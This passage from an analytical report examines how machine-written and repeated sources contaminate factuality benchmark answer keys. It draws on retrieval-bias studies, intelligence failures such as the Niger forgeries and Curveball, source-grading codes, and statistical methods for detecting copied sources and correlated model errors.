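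Yu and colleagues graded the answers against an unaltered key, so a model lost points when it repeated a false claim from a page. With a live-search checker like SAFE, the same model could gain points for repeating that claim.

### Search programs that favour machine-written text

A checker that searches for its references is likely to read more machine-written pages if the search program ranks them higher. In a 2024 paper at KDD, a peer-reviewed computing conference, Dai and colleagues studied neural search models, which compare the meanings of texts and not just their keywords. They reported that these models tended to rank a machine-written passage above a human-written one with the same content, a tendency now known as source bias.

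Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result and looked for its cause. They used two collections in which the model Llama 2 had rewritten every passage while keeping its meaning, and they searched the original and rewritten passages together. The table shows how often each version of a relevant passage came first for the search model Contriever, before and after training on the queries and passages in MS MARCO.

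| Collection | Training on MS MARCO | Human version first | Llama 2 version first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | Before | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| Scientific claims | After | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Questions about Wikipedia | Before | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Questions about Wikipedia | After | 25.9% | 32.5% |

Contriever preferred human text until this training reversed the preference. Other search models without this training showed no consistent pattern. E5, for example, favoured Llama 2's version of the scientific passages but the human version of the Wikipedia ones. Training on machine-written passages produced a strong preference for machine-written text.

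*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that search models learn to rely on surface features that happen to predict relevance in their training data. Machine-written text has more of these features, so the models favour it. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword formulas vary in whether they favour human-written or machine-written text. If a benchmark uses live search, the share of machine-written text in its references could therefore change when the search company retrains its ranking model, even if the web stays the same.

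### Models that cite their own pages

A model that reads search results also selects which pages to rely on. The most striking evidence about this selection comes from Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* and its academic version, *RAG Collapse*. Graphite is a marketing agency whose founder teaches companies how to appear in search results and chatbot answers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that a single web page can change what a chatbot recommends. However, it has published its raw data.

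The researchers gave a model a question and the pages that a commercial chatbot or search engine had cited for that question, and collected ten answers. They had the model expand one answer into an online article, added the article to the sources, and asked the question again, repeating this process for up to 30 rounds. In other versions, new articles replaced the original pages one at a time or all at once. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended with ten answers that were essentially the same. With no new articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

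In nine repeats of a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, a different set of names remained at the end each time. The final answers within each repeat were unanimous, but the names they agreed on depended partly on chance. This is a reason to doubt that repeated agreement among a model's answers is a sign of truth.

In rounds where a model's own article competed with original pages, the model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, human-written originals 7.4% of the time and other machine-written originals 9.4% of the time. Part of the gap came from quality, since the model's own articles answered the question more directly. Among pages to which GPT-5.2 gave full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were 38.2% for the model's own articles and 13.3% for the originals. After allowing for eight quality scores, Graphite estimates that having written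 a page made a model 26 percentage points more likely to cite it. Whether a page was machine-written made no difference on its own.

Graphite interprets the remaining gap as a bias of models towards their own text, but a model may also cite its own article because it is convenient. The article began as an answer to the same question, drawn from the same sources, so it probably contains almost anything the model writes the next time. To separate the two explanations, Graphite would need to test whether a model cites another model's article, or a person's summary of the same sources, just as often, which it hasn't done.

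It also left out questions with a single correct answer, on the grounds that models already answer those consistently. Most SimpleQA questions are of that kind, so the 79.6% can't be applied to a factuality benchmark. The simulations may be more relevant to questions so obscure that a model gives a different wrong answer each time, but that is a guess.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrasting result. The experiment began with a pool of 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. In each of eleven rounds, a model wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, it saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten. The new texts joined the pool for the next round. The final pool held 1,440 papers, of which only the original 120 were real.

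The eight models in this part of the study came to cite real papers at a higher rate than machine-written ones. At first, a real paper had a 33% chance of being cited each time it was shown to a model. By the last round, the average was 63%, and for one model it was 92%. The rate for machine-written papers stayed between 27% and 34%. But real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%, because machine-written papers came to far outnumber them. Their final share of citations was nearly twice their 8.3% share of the pool, so the higher citation rate slowed the decline.

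Alemohammad and colleagues can't tell whether the models favored real research because it was real or just because the machine-written papers were worse. The two studies may not conflict, because Graphite added pages that repeated a model's own answer to a question before asking it that question again, and the second study had no equivalent step.

When eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose among the original 120 papers, they largely favoured the same ones. Eight human experts who saw the same titles and abstracts showed no comparable shared preference. Mixing the choices of all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess overlap between their reference lists. Anyone who uses models from all three companies to select or check sources therefore gets considerably less than three independent opinions about which source to use.

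### Questions written by Qwen and by Claude

If models favour their own text, a benchmark that one model wrote might favour other models from the same company. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IndustrialKnowEval* and found no such advantage. Their benchmark has 43,282 questions on fields such as metallurgy and rail transport, and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus wrote all of them from textbooks, standards and papers. For the test, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 new questions from 100 of the source texts, with the same instructions. Twelve models then answered both Qwen's and Claude's questions on these texts.

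The two Qwen models scored 2.2 percentage points lower on Qwen's questions than on Claude's, while the other ten models scored 0.5 points higher. The difference between the two groups is −2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to 1.1, so Qwen's questions are unlikely to give the Qwen models an advantage of much more than one point.

This is decent evidence that Qwen's way of writing questions doesn't favour Qwen models, but weaker evidence that false answers in the key don't favour them. Qwen-Plus had to take each answer from a source text, and people reviewed the questions, so its own factual errors were unlikely to get into the key. If 1% of the answers were false anyway and only the Qwen models repeated them, the formula for score distortion gives those models a gain of one point, which the interval doesn't rule out. The sample also included only two Qwen models and no Claude model,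 so it can't show whether Claude's questions favour Claude.

The ranking was less stable than the family comparison. The rank correlation between the two question sets was 0.79, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.91. GPT-6-sol came first and Llama-3.1-8B last on both, but DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped from joint fifth on Qwen's questions to tenth on Claude's. With only 300 questions in each set, much of that movement could be noise.

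*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports a similar result for tests of spotting anomalies in text. Models from four families wrote the tests, and no family got the highest accuracy on its own tests. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that every model ranked itself first on the translation benchmark it had written. They give two reasons. A model that writes both the source text and its translation avoids text that it can't translate well, and its phrasing habits suit its own later translations. The second effect was small in widely used languages and larger in languages with little training text, where each model falls back on a narrow set of patterns.

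Much of the disagreement may come from how much freedom the models had in what they wrote. For the part of the benchmark that Wang and colleagues compared, Qwen-Plus wrote multiple-choice questions from supplied documents, whereas Xu and colleagues' models made up whole texts. Letting a model draft benchmark questions is probably safer if every answer has to come from a given document, though the document still has to be right.

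### An experiment that would test a factuality benchmark directly

Nobody appears to have put false claims from models into a factuality benchmark's references and then rescored several models. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) comes close, but it put errors into the answers instead of the references and checked whether automatic factuality scores fell as they should.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap for a benchmark with short answers:

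1. Take several thousand questions whose answers people have confirmed in primary sources.
2. Ask two models from different companies, for example a GPT model and a Qwen model, to answer all of them from memory. Keep the questions that both get wrong in different ways. Count the questions on which they give the same false answer, and store those separately.
3. Make four keys for the questions that remain. One has the true answers, one has GPT's false answers, one has Qwen's, and one has equally plausible false answers that a person made up.
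4. Collect new answers from a dozen or more models, including other GPT and Qwen models, and score the same answers against all four keys.

Since the questions and answers stay the same, any change in a score must come from the key. The rate at which a model's answers match the true key is $t$, and the rate at which they match each false key is $m$. Together, these rates determine how far a wrong reference distorts a score. If GPT models match GPT's errors more often than they match Qwen's or the person's, contamination favours models related to the one that wrote the false key. If all models match every false key equally rarely, contamination does no more harm to a ranking than ordinary misprints. About 300 questions would usually be enough to tell a match rate of 30% from one of 20%.

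The questions on which GPT and Qwen gave the same false answer need a separate analysis, because errors like these could raise the scores of unrelated models too. It would help to include models of different ages. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) found that training models on each other's outputs can make them perform more alike on shared tasks, so newer models may have more errors in common.

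References made of documents or search results need a second stage. The researchers would insert the false claims into pages in a saved copy of the web, since publishing them on the real web would contaminate other people's references. They would write each claim once in the model's words and once in a person's, to separate the effect of wording, which showed up in Flores, from the effect of a false fact. A checking model would then grade the stored answers while the researchers varied how many pages repeated the false claim and how many gave the true one, to find how many copies of a false claim it takes before the checker accepts it.

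## Tracing a claim to its first source: methods from intelligence analysis

A checking model should judge a claim by the number of independent sources that support it, not the number of pages that repeat it. Intelligence agencies have also mistaken repetition for independent support, with far worse results, and have since written rules to prevent it. Most of those rules would work for a benchmark's answer key with little change.

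### What a second report is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Then a report arrives that is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by 4. Three independent reports of this kind multiply them three times:

$$0.25 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 16, \qquad \frac{16}{1 + 16} \approx 94\%.$$

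If the second and third reports merely copy the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so they don't change the odds. The final odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%.

Often the analyst doesn't know whether the reports are copies. Suppose there is an even chance that all three come from one original. The answer is not halfway between 50% and 94%. Say an original report makes the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and copies always repeat it. The chance of seeing three matching reports is then

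$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) = 0.656 \text{ if the claim is true,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) = 0.104 \text{ if it is false.}$$

The ratio is about 6.3, which raises the probability from 20% to only 61%. Three independent reports would very rarely all make the same false claim, so if the claim is false, the agreement almost certainly comes from copying. Even a moderate suspicion of copying therefore removes most of the value of the extra reports.

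### The forged uranium documents

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. They wrote that Iraq was trying to buy uranium, and that a foreign government service had reported that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reconstructs where this information came from.

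The statement about Niger rested mainly on three reports that one foreign service had given the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. One gave what it called the "verbatim text" of an agreement signed in July 2000 for 500 tons of uranium. In September 2002 the British government published a paper saying that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. In January 2003 President George W. Bush repeated the claim in the State of the Union address and attributed it to the British. By then an official could have come across the story in three intelligence reports, an American estimate, a British government paper and a presidential speech. An American intelligence official later said that people hadn't realised the same bad information was reaching them through different channels.

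The text of the agreement was a forgery. In October 2002 an Italian journalist had given the US embassy in Rome papers that included documents on the deal, and the State Department's analysts soon told other agencies that they doubted the papers were genuine. The CIA's weapons analysts didn't get copies until months later, and until then they kept answering officials' questions from the original reports without mentioning the doubts. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents, it saw at once that they were fake. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its three reports were based on the forgeries, and recalled them in early April 2003, after the invasion of Iraq had begun.

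One true detail had made the story more believable. Reports from 1999 showed that somebody was arranging a trip to Niger for Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, and the later reports mentioned the same trip. The earlier reports corroborated the trip but not any sale.

The forgeries also supported a wider conclusion. The main argument that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme was that it had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy rejected that argument but still agreed that the programme had restarted, partly because of the Niger story. Removing the forged documents should have changed that conclusion too. A benchmark builder who finds a bad source must also look for everything else that depended on it.

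Whether the British claim had the same source is still disputed. The Butler review, a British inquiry that reported in 2004, judged the claim well founded. It said that Britain had intelligence from several sources and had not seen the forged documents when it made its assessment. The CIA, however, told its director in June 2003 that without the forgeries it no longer had enough reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. The British government has not published the underlying reports, so outsiders can't settle the matter by tracing where each source got its information.

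### One informant and almost a hundred reports

The same American estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier assessments had said only that it could have them. The change was based largely on the claims of one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who said Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile factories.

Curveball was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but would not let Americans question him. It said he would refuse to speak to them, and at times that he spoke no English. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English and seemed hungover. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent out almost 100 reports of his statements.

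In the estimate, the agencies attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources, which was literally true:

| Source | Reports on mobile factories | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA declared them fabricated and recalled them in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took his statement back in October 2003, but nobody had recalled the report by 2005 |
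| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
| A fourth source | 1 | The WMD Commission calls the source problematic, but the details are classified |

Many reports from one person can mislead more than a few copies of a single report. Suppose each of Curveball's reports was only 1.1 times as likely if the factories existed as if they didn't. Someone who treated 100 such reports as independent would multiply the odds by almost 14,000, raising the probability that the factories existed from 20% to 99.97%. No analyst did this calculation, but the Commission found that a steady run of items on one topic in the president's daily briefing gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from one source. When the foreign service's representative told a senior CIA officer over lunch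 that Curveball might be a fabricator, the officer thought at the time that it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other sources.

Analysts who trusted Curveball looked for corroboration. They confirmed that some buildings were where he had placed them, and contractors found that his factory design would work. An officer from the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service objected that this showed he had been to a site, not that he knew of any weapons work there, and that he could have found some of his information in published material. She was right, because these checks confirmed related details without testing the claim itself. The one check that did test it contradicted him, as satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile units took. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites.

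After the invasion, American-led forces found two trailers, and the CIA cited them as evidence of the programme that Curveball had described. Curveball looked at photographs of the trailers and said that some parts resembled those in his factories. The trailers therefore seemed to corroborate his account, but their identification relied partly on him. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. Curveball also claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time.

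The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* notes that Curveball also swayed assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. The Silberman–Robb commission and the Senate intelligence committee both found that Secretary of State Colin Powell's claim to the United Nations about these weapons relied mainly on him, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

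Nobody had taken responsibility for checking the source. The Defense Intelligence Agency's officers told the Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging him was up to the analysts. The analysts could test whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he said. The Senate committee's 2004 report called the officers' attitude a serious lapse, and the Commission agreed. An answer key has the same gap if annotators assume that a page's publisher checked the answer when the publisher did not.

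### Recalling a discredited report

The failure involving the Iraqi National Congress source is the more instructive one for anyone who maintains an answer key, because the agencies knew from the notice of May 2002 that he was a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so an analyst who opened the report had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same source. By July, analysts were using the report again. It went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech in February 2003. An official who knew about the notice attended two meetings held to check the speech, but didn't realise that the passage under discussion came from this source.

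The WMD Commission also found that agencies had no electronic record of which finished papers relied on which sources. After they discredited a source, they couldn't readily find all the work that relied on it.

In August 2005 the first Director of National Intelligence, John Negroponte, ordered all the agencies to follow one procedure. The director's office, known as ODNI, updated it in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020). The main requirements are:

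- **Fixed terms.** A "substantive revision" changes the content of a report without invalidating it. A "substantive recall" withdraws the report because of serious doubts about its accuracy, its source or its reasoning. Agencies may no longer use looser labels such as "burn notice" or "fabrication notice".
- **Notice to every recipient.** The notice must go to everyone who received the original, say why the agency is revising or recalling it, and tell them what to do.
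- **Tracing forward.** Each agency must be able to find quickly any of its own products that repeat or rest on the recalled one, and must promptly tell the readers of those products.
- **A shared database.** Anyone about to use a report should be able to look up whether an agency has revised or recalled it.

The notices also have a standard data format, described in ODNI's *Revision Recall*, so that software can read them. These documents set out what agencies must do but don't show how well they do it.

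Benchmarks are least ready for the requirement to trace forward. When *Cureus* retracted its paper on dark circles under the eyes, a benchmark builder would have needed a list of the items that used the paper to act on the retraction. Even an answer key that stores a link for each answer may not be enough, because the link may lead to a health website that took the claim from the paper without linking to it.

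### What analysts have to write down about sources

Two ODNI directives from January 2015 govern how American intelligence analysts describe their evidence. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, requires them to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, distinguish information from assumptions, and explain what makes a judgment uncertain. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, gives the practical detail, and four of its provisions can also be applied to answer keys.

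Analysts should cite the "most original source" that has the information in a usable form. An annotator working under this rule would have to follow a Wikipedia article's footnote instead of stopping at the article. Analysts must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its age, motives, expertise or access to the facts. For a web page, an annotator might note that the author lived in the town it describes, or that the page names no author.

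The directive's third provision strongly encourages a short statement of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, including which ones are "meaningfully corroborative". From an honest statement of this kind, readers of the 2002 estimate would have learned that nearly everything about the mobile factories came from one man whom American agencies had never been able to question properly. SimpleQA stores links for each answer but has no field for an annotator to note that two of the linked sources copied a third.

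Finally, the agency must keep a record of any source that can change or disappear, such as a web page, for at least a year. A year is too short for a benchmark, which developers may still use two years after its release, so the builder should keep the saved copy for as long as anyone reports scores. A December 2024 standard for how agencies cite public and commercial data also covers AI-powered services, according to the Federal News Network.

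Training manuals turn these principles into checks. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) separates a check of the source from a check of the information, because an excellent source can pass on something that he or she heard at third or fourth hand. It warns that analysts can fall for circular reporting when they review the quality of information. Some of its questions could go straight into instructions for annotators:

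- Is the information first-, second- or third-hand?
- What changes has anyone made to it since its original collection?
- Who translated it, and did the translator know the technical terms?
- Has the person who wrote the report added his or her own opinion?

Asking the last question would have helped in 2002. The estimate said Saddam Hussein was "personally interested" in buying the aluminium tubes, a claim that came from one meeting with a foreign intelligence service. One CIA officer at the meeting thought the service's own officer had said it, but another remembered the exchange differently. The estimate did not mention any of this.

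The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) has its own version of the check. A summary of the method, *Quality of Information Check*, says to build a database of sources by type and date, review them all for accuracy, and identify the most critical ones. It recommends periodic reviews because judgments can otherwise become anchored to weak information.

### Grading the source apart from the claim

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. The code rates the source with a letter and the information with a number. The table combines NATO's wording with that of a US Army manual, which *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces.

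| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that nobody has enough information to give a grade, so they are not the worst grades, and they suit a website that appeared last month. Grading the source separately from the information would also have removed an ambiguity about Curveball. The 2002 estimate described him as "credible", by which analysts apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible. Ordinary readers would have thought that the agencies considered him reliable. From a code of F3, they would have learned that his story might be true and that nobody knew whether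 to trust him.

Analysts do not apply the code very consistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who tested it on 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts, review the earlier research. A 1968 study by Baker and colleagues found that people mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. Later work suggested that graders were using the source's reliability as a clue to whether the information was true. Reliable sources do tend to supply true information, so this isn't always a mistake, but when the letter determines the number, the number adds no further information.

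People who receive the codes also have trouble with them. In 1975 Samet asked US Army captains which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, based on reports with different codes, such as A3 for one camp and C1 for the other. In a separate task, the captains gave a probability for each code. In a third of cases, the two sets of answers conflicted or the probabilities were tied. Mandel and colleagues found in 2023 that analysts who rated the same item twice were less consistent on mixed codes, such as A5 or E1, than on A1 or E5. The samples were small, and Kelly and colleagues ran a larger study partly because they suspected that the scoring method had exaggerated the effect.

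A benchmark builder can still use the two grades, but should explain each grade in a sentence and, if possible, have different people assign them. Converting the codes into probabilities for use in calculations would be unwise because the captains' answers varied so much.

The code also can't detect circular reporting. A grade of 1 requires confirmation by independent sources, so the grader must already know which sources are independent. In 2018 the wrong release year for the Casio watch might well have earned a B1, because the BBC is usually reliable and Wikipedia gave the same year. The grader should therefore trace a claim to its source before grading it.

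### Tracing one benchmark item

Take the lighthouse at Port Ellery again, with the question "In what year did the lighthouse open?" An annotator finds five sources (all invented for this example), and four of them give 1878.

| Source | Year given | Where it got the year | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | 1878 | Cites the newspaper, but the sentence is two years older than the newspaper's article | An unsourced edit from 2023 |
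| Regional newspaper, 2025 | 1878 | The reporter says she used the encyclopedia | The same edit |
| Travel website | 1878 | Credits the encyclopedia | The same edit |
| Tourist board's page | 1878 | Gives no source, and the board doesn't reply to an email | Unknown |
| Harbour board's annual report for 1887 | 1887 | The board's own staff recorded the first lighting of the lamp | The report itself |

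The annotator would proceed as follows.

1. **List the sources.** Include the ones that disagree, and save a dated copy of each. Leave out pages that confirm only a neighbouring fact, for example that the lighthouse is made of granite, just as the location of a building did not confirm Curveball's story.

2. **Find where each source got the claim.** Follow links and footnotes, look up when the sentence first appeared in the encyclopedia, search for distinctive phrases that two pages share, and write to the author if there is one. It helps to ask whether the source would still give this year if the encyclopedia had never mentioned the lighthouse. If the newspaper's reporter had also looked at the harbour board's records, the newspaper would have a root of its own in those records, whatever else it cites.

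3. **Draw the chain.** An arrow runs from each source to whatever copied it. Here arrows run from the encyclopedia to the newspaper and the travel website, and one runs back from the newspaper to the encyclopedia's footnote. That loop is citogenesis, and the dates show that the encyclopedia's sentence came first.

4. **Merge the branches that share a root.** The encyclopedia, the newspaper and the travel website become one source. The tourist board's page is harder. It may go back to an old guidebook, but it gives the same unusual year as the encyclopedia and names no source. The cautious course is to put it with the encyclopedia until someone shows that it is independent, because a wrong merger only makes the annotator less confident, while a wrong separation creates confirmation that doesn't exist.

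5. **Count the roots.** Four pages against one have become one root against one. The count doesn't settle the answer, but it removes the false impression that 1878 has much more support.

6. **Grade the roots.** An unsourced edit by an unknown person is F5, since a record made at the time contradicts it. The harbour board's report is perhaps A2. The board ran the lighthouse and wrote the report in the year in question, but no second root confirms the date, so it can't have a 1.

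7. **Record what would cause a recall.** The stored answer is 1887. The annotator notes that it depends entirely on the harbour board's report, and that the item needs another look if an older list of lights includes Port Ellery, if an archivist finds that the report describes a replacement lamp, or if the archive withdraws the scan. If any of these things happens, the builder should notify everyone who has published a score on the benchmark, and not just correct the file.

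An answer with a single root depends on one document, as the American estimate depended on one man. Unlike him, the harbour board had direct access to the fact and no obvious reason to lie about it. Requiring two roots for every item would throw out many good answers about obscure subjects. A more sensible rule would accept one root if it is a record made at the time by someone in a position to know, and require two for anything weaker.

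### Where the comparison fails

An intelligence analyst who doubts a report can often ask the officer who collected it how the source knew. This was nearly impossible with Curveball because the foreign intelligence service handling him refused to give access to him. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the discrepancies in his story. Someone checking a web page can rarely get an answer to such a question, because many pages name no author and a site's owner may not know which sentences a model wrote.

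An annotator who asks a model where a claim came from, and believes the reply, is worse off than one who didn't ask. A chatbot will usually name a source when asked, but without a search it has no record of which training pages a statement came from, and the source it names may not exist. With a search, it may cite a real page that doesn't contain the claim, which was the most common failure Wiki Education found in the machine-written Wikipedia articles it checked. A source that a model names is still worth opening, because it may be the right one, but it shouldn't go into the chain until a person has found the claim there.

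A model's claim may also have no single source. The model could have combined a page about when work on the lighthouse started with a page about a lighthouse in another town, producing a date that appears in neither. Two models that give the same wrong date may have learned it from the same page, but no link or footnote records that connection. Tracing by hand can't uncover it, though comparing the models' errors statistically sometimes can.

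Benchmark builders have two advantages over intelligence analysts. First, they can publish the whole chain of sources for an item so that outsiders can find mistakes. Intelligence services conceal their sources even from allies, which is how one man's reports could circulate for years without anyone in Washington being able to vet him. Second, builders can drop a question if they can't find the original source for a date, whereas analysts had to give some answer about Iraq's weapons, however poor their evidence was. Dropping questions often would tilt a benchmark towards subjects with good archives, so builders should report how many they dropped and what those questions were about.

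## Telling copied sources from independent ones by their shared errors

The tourist board's page about the Port Ellery lighthouse gives the wrong year, 1878, and names no source, so an annotator can't trace the year any further through documents. But the page probably states other facts, which the annotator can compare with the encyclopedia's. If both correctly say that the tower is made of granite, that is little evidence of copying, because any careful writer would say so. If both also misspell the first keeper's name in the same odd way, one of them probably copied the other, or both copied something else. Independent sources seldom make the same mistake, because there are many ways to get a fact wrong.

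Editors of ancient texts have used this principle since the 19th century. Most Greek and Latin works survive only in manuscripts that scribes copied from older ones, now mostly lost. Editors work out which manuscripts are related by comparing their mistakes, a method usually named after the German philologist Karl Lachmann. They ignore correct passages, since two scribes could have copied the same correct text from different manuscripts.

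In 1937 another German scholar, Paul Maas, described two kinds of error that help show how manuscripts are related. A "conjunctive" error is one that two manuscripts share and two scribes are unlikely to have made independently, so it shows that the manuscripts are related. A "separative" error appears in one manuscript but not in another, and no scribe could have noticed and corrected it, so the second manuscript doesn't descend from the first. If ten manuscripts turn out to be copies of an eleventh that survives, the editor sets all ten aside.

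Some shared mistakes don't show that one source copied another. When two lines end with the same word, a scribe's eye easily jumps from one to the other, so two scribes can skip the same line independently.

### A calculation for databases that copy one another

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned the principle into a calculation for websites and databases. Let $r$ be the share of items that a source gets wrong when it works alone, $n$ the number of equally likely wrong values for each item, and $c$ the share of items that a copier copies. Two independent sources give the same true value with probability $(1-r)^2$ and the same false value with probability $r^2/n$. If one copies the other, the probabilities are

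$$P(\text{same true value}) = c(1-r) + (1-c)(1-r)^2, \qquad P(\text{same false value}) = cr + (1-c)\frac{r^2}{n}.$$

With an error rate of 10%, ten possible wrong values and a copier that copies 80% of items, the results are as follows.

| On one item, the two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.81 | 0.882 | 1.09 |
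| The same false value | 0.001 | 0.0802 | 80 |
| Different values | 0.189 | 0.0378 | 0.2 |

It takes about 50 shared true values to weigh as much as one shared false value.

Suppose the tourist board and the encyclopedia both give dates for the same 20 local events, and the annotator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that one copied the other. The sources agree on 17 correct dates and two false ones, and differ on one. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all 20 dates raises the odds of copying by a factor of about 5,500, which brings the probability to 99.9%. If the sources had agreed on the 17 correct dates and differed on the other three, the probability would have fallen below 1%.

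This method requires knowing which values are false, which is often what the annotator is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues' program therefore alternates between estimating which sources copy and holding a vote on each item, in which likely copies count for less. It then uses the winning values to estimate the copying again. If three sources give the same value and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, they count as about 2.1 votes.

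They illustrate this with five sources that list where five database researchers work. Only the first source is right about everyone, and the fourth and fifth copied the third. A plain vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. In its first round, the program also estimates an 87% chance that the first two sources are linked by copying, because they share three values. That estimate drops to 18% once the vote suggests those values are probably true, but the program still flags the three sources that share false values. It then gets four researchers right, and all five when it also gives accurate sources more weight.

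The program must allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise a much-copied source wins the first vote, its errors count as true, and the sources that copied it appear to share only true claims. A benchmark builder who starts from the most common answer on the web makes the same mistake.

### Which source is the copy

Dong and colleagues use accuracy to infer who copied whom, which shared errors alone don't show. Suppose the encyclopedia and a travel website agree on 80 lighthouse dates, and 95% of those are correct. If the encyclopedia is also right about 95% of its other dates, but the website is right about only half of its others, the website is probably the copier, because the shared dates are much more accurate than the ones it found itself. If both sources are equally accurate throughout, this test can't show which one copied, and the annotator needs dated copies of the pages.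 The annotator can count independent sources without knowing the direction, because the two count as one either way.

Dong and colleagues used 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores to try to work out who wrote each book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote among the stores was right for 71% of them, a vote that gave less weight to copied listings for 83%, and one that also took the stores' accuracy into account for 87%. The stores that others seemed to copy most weren't especially reliable. A plain vote among the ten most copied was right for only 58% of the books.

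The method detects exact copies more easily than loose ones. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, Dong and colleagues added sources that all gave the same false value for one item. Even 1,000 of them couldn't get the false value accepted if they copied everything else from one another. Six were enough if they copied only half of their other values and made up the rest, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if the source they copied was right about everything else. Machine-written websites could resemble this last group, since a model can get most facts right and word each page differently while repeating one invented date.

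### Mistakes that many sources make independently

The ratio of 80 depends on the assumption that all ten wrong values are equally likely. Let $h$ be the chance that two sources which are both wrong, and independent, give the same wrong value. The ratio for a shared false value is then

$$\frac{c}{rh} + (1 - c).$$

If ten errors are equally likely, $h$ is 0.1. But suppose the lighthouse has a foundation stone marked 1885, and nine out of ten writers who get the opening year wrong take it from the stone. Then $h$ is about 0.81 and the ratio falls to 10. If the stone also misleads half of all writers, $r$ is 0.5 for this item and the ratio is only 2.2. The ratio for a shared true value would be 1.8, so the shared mistake is hardly stronger evidence of copying than a shared true value.

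An annotator should therefore look for arbitrary mistakes, such as a wrong third digit in a population figure, and ask whether a person could easily have made each one without copying it. Even a strange mistake can arise twice. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have come once from a bad scan and again from a mistranslation from Farsi.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

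Language models may have learned from the same pages or from one another's output. Comparing their wrong answers can reveal this even though no link or footnote records it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, against 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the second it was 42%, against 13%.

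Having the same developer raised the rate by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average also shared more of their errors than an average pair, by about 13 points on the first leaderboard and about 5 on the second. A Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, but they chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

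Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. The measure is

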